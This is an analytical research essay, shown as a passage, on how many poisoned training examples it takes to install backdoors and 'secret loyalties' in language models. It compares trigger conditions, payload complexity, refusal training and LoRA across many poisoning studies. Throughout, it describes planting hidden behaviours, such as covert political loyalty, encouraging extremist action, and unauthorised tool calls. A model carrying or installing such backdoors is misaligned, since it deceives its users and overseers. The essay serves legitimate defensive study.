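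$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

If the network gave the correct string rule a weight of one in a thousand, about 1,000 examples would be enough instead of 9,000. Such weights are hard to measure in a language model, so this version can fit the experimental results but doesn't predict them.

The large number of possible trigger strings also hardly matters, because each poisoned example rules out nearly all of them. A learner that looked for 8-token sequences shared between examples could identify the trigger from two or three of them.

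The formula also assumes that the learner already has all 1,000 features as clear yes-or-no facts. Text length nearly fits this assumption, and language models probably have usable features for Harry Potter and emotional distress. A condition that required the model to learn a new feature could take many more examples, which the formula doesn't count.

Finally, if the condition holds for 1% of inputs, a model that never shows the payload has an overall error rate of only 1%. A guarantee of low overall error therefore doesn't guarantee that the backdoor works, and the figures of 9,000 and 2,200 can't be compared directly with the numbers of poisoned examples in experiments.

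Contextual features have one disadvantage that a rare string lacks, which is that they tend to occur together. Suppose some irrelevant feature appears in half of all prompts that meet the condition. The chance that it appears in all of $k$ poisoned examples is $0.5^k$, which falls below 5% after five examples. But if the irrelevant feature appears in 99% of such prompts, ruling it out with the same confidence takes about 300:

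$$0.99^k \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298$$

Many features like this occur alongside the loyalty's condition. For example, people with extreme views about a politician usually also sound angry and talk about politics. A single near-miss negative that has one of these features but not the condition can be as effective as hundreds of poisoned examples. This would explain why a model can learn a context roughly from few examples but need many more to learn it precisely. The 300 in this example is still far below 39,000, though, so overlapping features would have to be very hard to separate to account for the whole gap.

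A direct test would keep Lamerton and Roger's training conversations and near-miss negatives, but replace every encouragement to act with the baseline's short declaration of love. This would change the payload while keeping the condition the same. If the model still needed tens of thousands of conversations, the condition would be the main cause of the gap. If a few hundred were enough, the cause would be the loyalty model's payload.

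## Whether a more complex payload takes more examples

Lamerton and Roger have a good case for their view that the payload caused the gap. Every poisoned example for their baseline contained the same sentence, so each one changed the weights in much the same way. In the loyalty data, two encouraging replies to different users may share little wording, so training on one should help less with the other. If this explains the gap, a backdoor with an exact trigger sentence should also need thousands of examples when the model has to compose its payload for each prompt.

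### Three kinds of complexity

A payload can be complex in three ways. Its outputs can be long and vary widely. The right output can depend on the rest of the prompt. Or the model may have to pursue an aim by choosing its own actions, instead of giving a kind of response that its trainers picked in advance.

Information theory separates variety from dependence on the prompt. If $X$ is the prompt without its trigger and $Y$ is the output, then

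$$H(Y)=I(X;Y)+H(Y\mid X)$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the variety of outputs as the average number of bits needed to record which one appeared. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the part of that variety that the prompt determines, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the rest, such as a free choice of wording. All three are zero when the payload is a fixed sentence. When it is random characters, $H(Y)$ is large but $I(X;Y)$ is zero. When the payload repeats the prompt, the prompt determines the whole output, so $H(Y\mid X)$ is zero.

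This formula doesn't cover the pursuit of an aim. Two models could respond identically to every training prompt, one out of habit and the other to achieve an aim, and differ only in new situations.

| Payload | Varied outputs | Depends on the prompt | Pursues an aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | No | No | No |
| Random characters | Yes | No | No |
| Repeating the prompt | Yes | Entirely | No |
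| Encouragement written for each user | Yes | Partly | Not necessarily |
| Advancing someone's interests by any suitable means | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The model with the narrow loyalty gives varied replies that depend on the conversation, but it doesn't seem to have learned an aim. If its aim were to help the politician, it should have done so reliably under Petri too. Lamerton and Roger suggest that fine-tuning "produced an especially narrow behaviour". Learning an aim is therefore a poor explanation for why training took 60,000 conversations.

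### Why varied responses look harder to learn

The surprisal of a response is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives it. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. Suppose the original model gives a fixed declaration of love a probability of about one in a billion, which is a surprisal of 30 bits. After some training, the model gives the sentence a probability close to one whenever the trigger appears, and the surprisal falls to nearly zero. Further copies then teach it almost nothing, so a hundred copies contain about 30 bits to learn rather than 3,000.

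Now suppose the payload is advice written for each user. Each response has 100 tokens with an average surprisal of 2 bits, or 200 bits in all. Say that 50 of those bits arise because the original model rarely gives this kind of advice, and the other 150 because there are countless ways to word it. All the responses share the 50 bits, so the model can learn them once. The 150 bits come back with each new response. A hundred responses therefore contain

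$$50+100\times150=15{,}050\ \text{bits}$$

The model learns the fixed sentence once, but it meets new wording in the advice however long training continues. This seems to favour Lamerton and Roger's explanation. However, a test for the payload doesn't ask for any particular wording. If $A(x)$ is the set of all responses to prompt $x$ that would count as the payload, a better measure of what the model must learn is

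$$-\log_2\sum_{y\in A(x)}P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

In the example this comes to 50 bits, which is not much more than 30.

For Lamerton and Roger's smallest model, the figure may have been far lower. Before training, that model gave loyal-looking responses in 14 of 20 Petri conversations, and $-\log_2 0.7$ is about half a bit. That rate counts whole conversations, with an agent that knew what it was trying to elicit, and the larger models may have started further from the payload. But an untrained model would surely respond to a remark about a sunset by declaring its love for a politician far less often than that, so by this measure the baseline's payload was the more demanding one for the smallest model.

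Varied wording could still slow learning by adding noise. As with a rare trigger string, what the examples share adds up faster than what varies between them. If the random push from each example's wording is $n$ times as strong as the shared push towards the payload, the shared push dominates once there are more than $n^2$ examples. That threshold is 100 examples for $n=10$ and 2,500 for $n=50$. These values are invented, but a large enough $n$ could explain the gap. Measuring the real $n$ would require experiments that change the payload.

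### Changing the payload but not the trigger

In an early comparison of payloads, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They poisoned 0.1% of the data, or about 100 million tokens, and later gave the models ordinary chatbot training on clean data. Three of their payloads had a trigger:

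- **Gibberish.** The model replies with random characters.
- **Repetition.** The model repeats the prompt, which could expose private instructions.
- **Harmful compliance.** The model answers a request that it should refuse.

A fourth had no trigger. It made the model favour one product over a rival, or state a false claim as fact, whenever a user compared the two things.

Three of the four had a measurable effect after the chatbot training. The gibberish payload appeared on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Models with more than a billion weights leaked more of their prompts through the repetition backdoor than clean models did under a handwritten attack. The false beliefs and product preferences also persisted, though the test was fairly easy because the model only had to give a higher probability to a prepared answer favouring the target than to one favouring the rival.

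Harmful compliance did not persist. The trigger still changed the model's replies, but they were often incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn complex patterns such as answering an unsafe request coherently. This is some support for the idea that payload complexity matters, but the later safety training also worked directly against only this payload.

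The gibberish result is strong evidence that variety alone doesn't make a payload slow to learn. Every poisoned reply was a different random string of 256 bytes. If all byte values were equally likely, each reply had a surprisal of 2,048 bits, which no amount of training could reduce. But the model only had to learn what kind of text to produce, and the payload worked even when only 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens, was poisoned.

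Zhang and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates only for gibberish, their most effective payload, so their experiment doesn't show whether repetition or harmful compliance would need more data.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a later paper from a team including several of the same researchers, used a payload with almost no variety, in which an AI agent issues one fixed command after the trigger. The models again trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. With a rare string as the trigger, a model with 4 billion weights issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5% of test prompts. If variety were the main obstacle, this payload should have been easier to install than gibberish, though the two results aren't directly comparable because the agents had different later training and a different kind of test. But when the trigger was a file path containing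 a particular company's name, the same command appeared on 92.7% of prompts, so the trigger made a large difference even with the payload unchanged.

The closest thing to a controlled test is in *SpecGuard*, a study of backdoor detection by Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the text-length backdoors. The team trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on 10,000 conversations for three epochs. They used the same training procedure and the same trigger, a short nonsense word, and changed only the payload.

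| Payload | Activation rate |
|---|---|
| Short fixed sentence | 100% |
| Scam message of 95 tokens | 100% |
| Incorrect security advice | 100% |
| Computer code with a hidden flaw | 100% |
| Promotion of a chosen brand, with no fixed response | 44% |

The model learned the 95-token message as reliably as the short sentence, so length made no visible difference. The 44% for brand promotion fits the idea that a composed payload is harder to learn, but the promotion was meant to appear only in conversations about technology, which added a contextual condition. Wen and colleagues don't report how the promotion's activation rate changed with the number of examples, so it could have still been rising at the end of training or have levelled off early.

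The rate may also have been low because each example contained little to learn from. Wen and colleagues measured how often the backdoored model accepted words proposed by a small clean model. The acceptance rate fell by 51 percentage points when the payload was the fixed sentence, but rose by 3 points when it was brand promotion. The promotional responses were hardly distinguishable from ordinary ones, partly because more than half of them contained no promotion. Even a response that does promote the brand may differ from an ordinary one in only a few words, so most of the loss comes from text unrelated to the brand.

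Other fixed-trigger experiments give approximate minimum numbers of examples. The table combines those results with whether the model had to compose its payload.

| Model | Payload | Composed for each prompt | Poisoned examples | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | One label | No | 23 for over 90% activation | *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answers to harmful requests | Yes | About 30 for 80% | Souly and colleagues |
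| GPT-3.5 | The word "Sure" | No | About 50 | Tan and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | A switch to another language | Yes | 50 to 90 for over 80% | Souly and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | One fixed command | No | At least 750 for 90% | *SilentCall* |

The composed payloads did not need more examples as a group. In the two GPT-3.5 results, which are the most similar pair, a one-word reply took roughly as many examples as a switch of language. The Llama result is even harder to reconcile with Lamerton and Roger's explanation, because the model had to write a different answer to every request and still needed only about 30 examples. These studies used different learning rates, tests and clean data, so small differences between rows mean little. But none of these composed payloads should have worked if composing one took tens of thousands of examples.

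The fixed command in *SilentCall* needed the most examples, although the near misses in its training data may be responsible. The payload also includes not mentioning the command to the user. When the researchers put the same command and its result into the original model's context, it mentioned the command in over 90% of its replies. The backdoored models never mentioned it when they always chose the most likely next token. The researchers hadn't rewarded silence. The poisoned conversations kept their original replies, which didn't mention the command, so the same examples taught both parts of the payload.

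*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) combines several triggers with several payloads, but it doesn't show how many examples each payload needs, because it sets the numbers in advance. It uses 500 poisoned examples for refusing ordinary requests and 800 for inserting an insecure line into code.

Two collections of small models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face are closer to the loyalty. *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, by ShayanShamsi, combines broad or narrow activation with a fixed or context-dependent action, but its description gives no example counts or activation rates. *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, by xero91, gives activation rates but no example counts for ten narrow loyalties. Although all ten models favour their principal in the same way, by slanting their answers on one topic, and use the same LoRA set-up, their activation rates range from 50% to 100%.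 Each rate is a multiple of one twelfth, so it is probably based on about a dozen test prompts, and some of the spread may be chance.

The missing experiment would keep Lamerton and Roger's sunset sentence as the trigger and use encouraging replies from the loyalty data as the payload. The results with composed payloads suggest that this would take tens or hundreds of examples. Haselhorst and colleagues' romantic-tone model also supports this estimate, since it combined a composed payload with a contextual condition and was trained on at most about 500 different poisoned examples.

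### Whether pursuing an aim takes more examples

The general secret loyalty that many researchers worry about is more complex than anything Lamerton and Roger trained. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* distinguishes the two by who chooses the behaviour. In an ordinary backdoor, the attacker decides both when the model will misbehave and what it will do. In a secret loyalty, the attacker supplies only a goal, such as advancing someone's interests, and the model works out how to serve it. The essay is mainly about loyalties that operate all the time, without a password.

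Such a model would need several things that an ordinary backdoor doesn't:

- a representation of the principal, distinct from other people and organisations;
- a representation of what the principal wants;
- the ability to notice opportunities to help;
- a judgement about whether acting would be too risky;
- a way to choose an action that suits the situation.

Because of these requirements, the essay predicts that a loyalty would need much more poisoned data. If it does, filtering the data would work better as a defence, although the essay calls the size of the difference uncertain. The essay also suggests that an attacker who could change the written principles a developer uses in training might install a general goal without many examples.

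The reader who disagreed in the comments gave the example of telling a model, in a prompt, that it is secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party and that an unexpected mention of bluebells means it has an opportunity to help. With no further training, the model would know what the party is, roughly what it wants and when a mention of bluebells was unexpected.

The author accepted that the model has this knowledge, but gave an example of why a lasting disposition could still be hard to instil. Training data might show the model helping users who openly support the party, but it would be uncertain whether the model would learn a general loyalty from this and act on it in a very different setting, such as writing code for a military project.

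The reader then pointed out that hidden bias is common in human writing. Advertisers, influencers and propagandists favour something while trying not to be obvious about it. A model trained on their text should already be able to imitate this, so fine-tuning would only have to connect the behaviour to a cue.

The reader and the author are partly answering different questions. The reader's prompt shows how little a model may need to be told, while the author is asking how many examples it takes to change what a model does without a prompt. A behaviour could be easy to describe but slow to learn from examples, especially if the examples also fit a simpler behaviour. For instance, conversations in which a model helps a party's supporters would also fit a rule of agreeing with whatever the user believes.

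### Broad behaviour from few examples

The reader's main evidence was *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a December 2025 paper by Betley, Cocola and colleagues. As the reader describes it, the researchers fine-tuned a model on harmless-looking biographical details about Adolf Hitler, such as the name of his dog, but left out his own name. The model inferred whom the details described and answered as Hitler, but only when the prompt included an instruction to use a particular format. Lamerton and Roger cite the same paper for backdoors that emerge when a model generalises from individually harmless training examples.

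In a similar experiment with GPT-4.1, Dubiński and colleagues found that 90 biographical answers were enough to bring out a historical figure's views, manner and life story, even though these make up a complex payload.

The essay's author objected that imitating a well-known person is very different from reasoning strategically on someone's behalf. The objection is fair, since claiming to be Hitler is much easier than noticing an unusual opportunity to help a principal and judging the risk. These results are therefore weak evidence about a general secret loyalty, but they are more relevant to the narrow loyalty, which also requires the model to adopt a recognisable manner under some condition.

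The "Sure" backdoor is an even clearer case of a small payload producing a larger behaviour. When Tan and colleagues gave their models harmful requests containing the trigger, the models often continued past "Sure" and complied. The training data contained no harmful answers, so the models must have composed them using abilities they already had.

Behaviours a model learns on one topic also spread to others. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trained models to adopt a persona on one topic and tested them on others. Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, appeared at about the same rate on new topics as on the training topic. This held whether the researchers changed earlier or later layers of the model. The result suggests that the model learned something common to all the sycophantic answers, much like the 50 shared bits in the invented example, instead of learning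 each type of answer separately.

Training examples don't have to show the behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, some poisoned documents were sample conversations in which the agent issued the command, while others stated in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command. The prose worked at least as well as the conversations for every combination of trigger and model size. A model that can act on a written rule needs fewer demonstrations of the behaviour, or none.

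These results all concern behaviours that a model could produce fairly easily once trained to do so. When Anthropic published the results of the study by Souly and colleagues, which some of its researchers worked on, it cautioned that it was unclear whether a small, fixed number of examples would also be enough for more harmful behaviours.

### Complexity relative to what the model already knows

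These results make more sense if complexity depends on the model as well as the payload. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give a definition that separates the two. The complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$ is the length of the shortest computer program that performs the task at least that well. Its complexity relative to a model with weights $\theta$ is the length of the shortest program that does so with access to the model:

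$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\,\}$$

The program can contain a prompt, training data or new weights. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. To find short programs that contain training data, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the model to compress each batch of examples before training on it. This compression uses the same idea as surprisal, because text to which the model already assigns a high probability takes few bits to store.

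Some of the programs were very short. One of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score on a set of school maths problems to 72.2%. Before any adaptation, the models tested had scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Solving these problems without a language model would presumably take an enormous program, since it would have to understand English as well as do the arithmetic. The task is therefore complex in itself, even though a short program is enough once the model is available.

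The same task can also become simpler as a model receives more training. After only its initial training, Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on the maths problems. After instruction training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly changed the score. The instruction training had included data for this task, which probably explains part of the reduction in program length.

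The imagined prompt about bluebells is 40 words long, or about 2,000 bits as plain text. If it worked as the reader expected, it would put a low upper limit on the complexity of that loyalty relative to the model under this framework. But a behaviour with low complexity may still take many fine-tuning examples. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments, the shortest useful programs relied on prompts, and those that trained on examples were longer. Performance on some tasks also keeps improving with much more data, so the number of examples needed depends on the required performance.

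Still, teaching a model a varied behaviour doesn't always take a huge dataset. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhou and colleagues in which 1,000 examples taught a model that had only been pretrained to follow instructions well. General instruction-following requires more varied responses, and depends more on the prompt, than encouraging one kind of user to act.

Evidence also suggests that a model's existing representations affect what it learns from a given dataset. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activations on test prompts before fine-tuning it on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, and used them to predict how aligned its answer to each prompt would be afterwards. Zhao and colleagues trained models on one behaviour in the default setting, then on a second behaviour under a particular system message.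 In every pair of behaviours they tested, the earlier training made the second behaviour spread further. Neither study counted the examples needed, but both suggest that the same data can have quite different effects depending on the model's starting point.

A few dozen examples have been enough to teach models payloads that vary and depend on the conversation. For Lamerton and Roger's payload-complexity explanation to be right, the encouragement would therefore have to be complex relative to what Qwen-2.5 can already do. That seems unlikely, because the model can already write persuasively about politics and knows who the politician is.

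One could test this by training the same loyalty to a famous politician and to an invented one. If relative complexity matters, loyalty to the invented politician should take more examples, because the training data would also have to teach the model who the politician is and what would help them. The reader who proposed the bluebells prompt similarly expected that a model secretly supporting a fictional pipefitters' union would act less predictably unless its training included more information about the union.

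## Whether the model's existing habits explain the gap

A model's existing habits may matter as much as its knowledge in determining how many examples a behaviour needs. A chatbot has no settled response to an odd remark about a sunset, so a trainer can teach it almost any response. But safety training has usually taught the model to refuse requests for help with political violence. Some of the poisoned examples used to install the loyalty may have been needed to overcome that refusal rather than to teach a condition or a payload. If so, the same payload should need more examples wherever the model has a stronger habit of doing something else.

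### One payload, with and without a trigger phrase

In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train two versions of Qwen3-8B to make the same unauthorised tool call, contacting an outside server before answering. One version was meant to make the call only when the prompt contained a set phrase, and the other on every prompt. The phrase version learned the behaviour abruptly at 40 to 45 poisoned examples, while the every-prompt version needed about 3,000 to reach a similar level.

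That is a ratio of between 67 and 75. Lamerton and Roger's headline figures also give about 67. The match is a coincidence, but this case shows that a gap this large can arise with the payload unchanged. It also shows that adding a condition doesn't always increase the number of training examples needed to install a behaviour, since here it greatly reduced that number.

The paper is mainly about reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own attempts at a task and strengthens those that score well. This later training amplified the tool calls because they led to more correct answers. Lai and colleagues don't state whether their figures of 40 to 45 and 3,000 come from before or after reinforcement learning. The timing matters for the comparison with Lamerton and Roger, who used supervised fine-tuning alone.

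The paper's other results suggest that the reported thresholds were measured before reinforcement learning. A model trained on 500 every-prompt examples made the call on 2% of tasks at the start of reinforcement learning and 97% at the end, so it didn't need 3,000 examples once reinforcement learning had amplified the behaviour. In the phrase version, 30 examples, also fewer than the reported threshold, were enough for reinforcement learning to amplify the behaviour. This evidence is not conclusive, because the 97% comes from the tasks used in reinforcement learning, and rates on new prompts were much lower. Another every-prompt model reached nearly 100% on its training tasks but only about 20% on new ones.

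### Old habits or contradictory examples

Lai and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because few training prompts contain the phrase, while the every-prompt version has to overcome "the model's strong prior toward direct answering on every input". They offer this as a hypothesis and report no experiment that tests it.

The model's habits from before fine-tuning can't fully explain the gap. The original model would presumably answer a maths problem directly with or without the trigger phrase, so in both the fixed-trigger and conditional versions, training on the poisoned prompts had to overcome the same habit. The difference probably comes from the clean examples in the fine-tuning data, which were multiple-choice questions, school maths problems and database queries with ordinary answers.

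For the every-prompt version, the clean examples contradict the poisoned ones, because similar prompts have different target responses. Suppose the model can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and a share $s$ of them are poisoned. If the model makes the call with probability $p$, each poisoned example pushes the log-odds of the call up in proportion to $1-p$, and each clean example pushes them down in proportion to $p$. The average push is

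$$s(1-p)-(1-s)p = s-p$$

Training stops pushing $p$, the model's probability of making the call, up or down when it equals $s$, the share of training examples that make the call. The model therefore ends up making the call about as often as its training examples do. To make it on half of all prompts, the model needs as many poisoned examples as clean ones. In the phrase version, if nearly every training prompt with the phrase is poisoned, $s$ is close to 1 for those prompts, and there are few clean examples to train the model against making the call.

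On this account, the number of poisoned examples needed, 3,000, depends on how much clean data was in the mix, and doubling the clean data would roughly double it. If the obstacle were only a habit from before fine-tuning, the amount of clean data should matter much less. Lai and colleagues don't report runs that would separate the two explanations. It is also unclear how much clean data they used. They say that poisoned examples made up less than 1% of the fine-tuning data, which would mean a dataset of more than 300,000 examples, but they also say that 2% was the lower of the two shares they tried.

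Clean examples may even have reduced the number of poisoned examples the phrase version needed. In *Homeopathic Learning*, small sets of poisoned examples that failed to install a backdoor on their own did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The effect appeared in language models and in an image classifier. The proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature of the input matters, and the clean ones single out the trigger. The same clean data could therefore make the phrase version easier to install and the every-prompt version harder.

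A condition reduces the number of training examples needed only if the model can recognise it. Lai and colleagues compared nine trigger phrases before reinforcement learning. With the best ones, which resembled standard task instructions, the model made the call on 94% to 95% of prompts containing the phrase and on 0% to 18% of prompts without it. With short fragments of medical text, it made the call on 28% to 29% of prompts without the fragment, nearly as often as a model trained to make the call every time (32%). The fragments were rare in general text, so rarity wasn't enough to make the model selective. Lai and colleagues think the length of the phrase mattered more.

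The loyalty's condition is much harder to pick out than an instruction-like phrase, so it may have brought little of this saving. But the training data contradicted the loyalty less than it contradicted the every-prompt tool call. The near-miss negatives pair similar conversations with refusals, but the poisoned conversations outnumbered them almost two to one. By the formula, a model that couldn't tell the poisoned conversations from the negatives would still move towards encouraging the user in about 65% of them all. The negatives could make selectivity slow to learn, but they couldn't have kept activation near zero for tens of thousands of examples.

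### How much refusal training adds

Training the loyalty still had to overcome refusals the model had learned in earlier training. Lamerton and Roger's instructions to the Petri agent describe the payload as assistance the model "would normally refuse". The baseline's payload was a declaration of love, so training it did not have to overcome such refusals.

A simple calculation suggests that this obstacle is smaller than it sounds. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each poisoned example raises the log-odds of the payload by 0.4. If the original model gives the payload with probability $p_0$, the number of examples needed to bring it to 50% is

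$$k=\frac{1}{0.4}\,\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

Suppose each training example raises the log-odds of the payload by 0.4. A payload that starts at one in a thousand then needs about 17 examples to become as likely as not, and one that starts at one in a billion needs about 52. Making the payload a million times less likely only triples the count, because supervised fine-tuning pushes hardest on unlikely responses. The push is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the response's current probability, so it is close to its maximum when $p$ is tiny. The 0.4 is invented, and refusal training might also make each example less effective, but a low starting probability alone is a poor explanation for a gap of tens of thousands of examples.

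Habits can be a much greater obstacle in reinforcement learning, because a response the model never produces can't earn a reward. When Lai and colleagues ran the same 600 steps of reinforcement learning on an every-prompt model with less poisoned data, the training did not amplify the tool call at all.

They also tried to use reinforcement learning to make models recommend one brand of 3D printer. Qwen3-8B originally preferred a rival brand, but over training, mentions of that brand fell from 64% of its answers to 21%, and mentions of the chosen brand rose from 7% to 68%. Claude Haiku 4.5's habit of refusing to repeat the promotion kept it from learning the preference, but it did learn to make the tool calls. Lamerton and Roger's training data instead supplied the unwanted responses, so the model didn't have to produce them before it could learn them.

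The fine-tuning runs by Souly and colleagues are a good check on the calculation. Their payload was also one that the model would normally refuse, and their data included refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, yet the model learned the backdoor from datasets of only about 1,000 examples. If refusal training added thousands of examples to what a payload needs, this backdoor should have failed.

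Refusal may be easy to overcome because it often depends on the first few words of a response. Tan and colleagues describe their "Sure" backdoor as a gate on the model's behaviour rather than a mapping from prompts to particular content. After writing "Sure", some open models went on to comply but GPT-3.5 stopped, so changing the opening isn't always enough. The training data for a model like GPT-3.5 would probably have to show more of the harmful response.

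Both of these backdoors used fixed triggers, so overcoming refusal could still take many training examples when the condition is contextual. Haselhorst and colleagues' sexist-content model is evidence against this, since it learned to respond in a way the original model normally would not from at most about 500 different poisoned examples.

The KL penalty also pulls a model back towards its old behaviour, but mainly in ordinary conversations.

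### What the untrained models already did

Refusal can explain the gap only if the models refused to begin with, and the smallest one often didn't. Before loyalty training, the 1.5B model gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 audits by the fully informed Petri agent, compared with 8 of 20 afterwards. If training had made no difference, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about 11% of the time, so these audits don't establish that training made the model less willing. But they show no sign of a strong refusal habit that thousands of examples had to overcome.

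This matters less for the gap, because the fixed-trigger baseline was a 7B model. Lamerton and Roger plot the audit rates for the untrained 7B and 32B models but don't give the figures in the text. They call the rates for untrained models in general "non-trivial" and single out the 1.5B model's 70% as notable, which suggests that the larger models gave such answers less often. The 7B model therefore probably had a stronger refusal habit for training to overcome, though it didn't always refuse.

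In their blog post, Lamerton and Roger find it unsurprising that less capable models frequently help, since the payload is help with something the user has asked for. In one audit, the untrained 1.5B model first urged caution and suggested avoiding violence, but it complied on the next turn, after the simulated user complained that its ideas were too slow and weak. The untrained models kept mentioning ethics and the law, whereas the trained models stopped once the loyalty activated. Training seems to have made the models help with fewer reservations, but marking each conversation only as loyal or not hides this difference.

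Much of what the smallest model learned may have been when to refuse. That would be its main task if the original model would already have encouraged extremists of any allegiance. After training, it misfired on only 2% of wrong-activation conversations and 1% of wrong-principal ones. The blog post supports this explanation, reporting that the models trained with negatives usually behaved better under Petri than the untrained ones, while the model trained without negatives did not. Lamerton and Roger also found it hard to tell from the trained 1.5B and 7B models' transcripts whether the models were loyal to the politician or generally willing to encourage extremism.

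Besides restraint, the smallest model learned to connect the politician with the behaviour to some extent. Lamerton and Roger also used five simpler auditing techniques, such as asking a model directly about its loyalty or writing the start of its answer. When the auditor knew the politician's name but not the activation condition, the trained 1.5B model revealed its loyalty in 7 of 150 attempts. The untrained models never did, even when the auditor knew everything, so the original model's general willingness to help doesn't explain the connection.

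The results across model sizes are also hard to reconcile with the idea that most of the examples were needed to overcome refusal. If they were, the 1.5B model should have had a large head start, yet all three models activated on about 70% of the main test conversations after training on the same data. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the head start, or all three may have stopped improving well before the end of training.

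Running the three untrained models on the same test would show how much the models had to learn. Lamerton and Roger ran 3,500 test conversations, 500 for each of seven trained models, so this would take only 1,500 more. The untrained models' activation and misfire rates would show how much of the 70% was new and how many misfires the training had to prevent.

Measuring how much refusal slows installation would take another training run. It would keep the loyalty's activation condition but replace the encouragement with something harmless that the model still has to compose for each conversation, such as a relevant remark about whales. Both payloads would be unusual and varied, but only the encouragement would conflict with safety training. If the whale remarks took nearly as many examples to install, refusal could not explain why the loyalty took so many.

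## Whether the training method explains the gap

LoRA installed the fixed-trigger backdoor quickly with the settings Lamerton and Roger used, so it isn't slow for every behaviour. But it could still have a limit that matters only for harder behaviours, and a quick result on an easy behaviour is no evidence against that.

### What the control leaves open

Separating the effect of the training method from the effect of the behaviour requires four measurements, because an easy and a hard behaviour must each be trained with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. In the table below, the LoRA row uses the published results as reported, roughly 800 samples for the easy behaviour and 60,000 for the hard one. The numbers in the other two rows are invented.

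| | Easy behaviour | Hard behaviour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 800 | 60,000 | 75 |
| Full fine-tuning, if the method makes no difference | 800 | 60,000 | 75 |
| Full fine-tuning, if LoRA slows only hard behaviours | 800 | 2,000 | 2.5 |

Both invented rows are consistent with the published result, because Lamerton and Roger measured only the LoRA row. If $N(m,b)$ is the number of samples that method $m$ needs to install behaviour $b$, the quantity that would distinguish the two cases is

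$$\frac{N(\text{LoRA},\text{hard})\,/\,N(\text{LoRA},\text{easy})}{N(\text{full},\text{hard})\,/\,N(\text{full},\text{easy})}$$

It equals 1 if the method makes no difference and 30 if LoRA slows only the hard behaviour.

The invented figure of 2,000 is plausible. Haselhorst and colleagues used full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, on the same 7B model and installed each of their four contextual behaviours with at most about 500 different poisoned examples. Their behaviours and tests differed from the loyalty's in other ways, so their result doesn't fill the missing cell, but retraining the loyalty with full fine-tuning would.

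### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Older comparisons gave some reason to suspect that LoRA explains the gap. As summarised in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that Llama-2-7B learned less with adapters of rank 16 or 64 than with full fine-tuning, both in continued training on raw text and in learning to follow instructions. Adapters of rank 256 matched full fine-tuning only for instruction following.

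*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports results more favourable to LoRA. The researchers tried ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate for each. On instruction-following and reasoning data, high-rank LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning did. Lower ranks matched it up to a number of steps that depended on the rank, then learned more slowly.

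The learning curves for different ranks were almost identical early in training. This matters for the control because the fixed-trigger backdoor reached full activation in 112 steps, while the loyalty runs lasted about 10,000. The backdoor may have been fully learned before rank could make any difference.

Rank 16 was probably high enough for the model to learn the loyalty. Thinking Machines cite an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per trained parameter, and say that memorising a typical text dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. If Lamerton and Roger adapted every large weight matrix in the 7B model, they trained about 40 million parameters, enough to store 80 million bits. If the responses in each of their 60,237 conversations totalled 1,000 tokens, memorising them all would take at most about 60 million bits. The adapter could then have stored every response word for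 word, and learning when to encourage a user should take far less capacity than that.

A more plausible problem is where Lamerton and Roger applied LoRA, which they don't specify. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention matrices alone learned more slowly, even from small datasets, and that a higher rank didn't make up for this. If the loyalty models had adapters only on those matrices, full fine-tuning might have installed the loyalty with fewer examples.

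In backdoor experiments, rank has had a modest effect. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that 25 poisoned examples gave an activation rate of 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. At rank 16, 18 or 19 examples were enough to reach about 53%, so halving the rank raised the number needed by roughly a third. *Poison with Style* (2026), which used coding style as the trigger for insecure code, also found that activation rose as rank increased from 4 to 32. That trigger is closer to an activation condition than a fixed string is, but the experiment didn't measure how many examples were needed at each rank.

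In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training three backdoors into a Llama model with 3 billion weights. They poisoned 2% of the data.

| Backdoor | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
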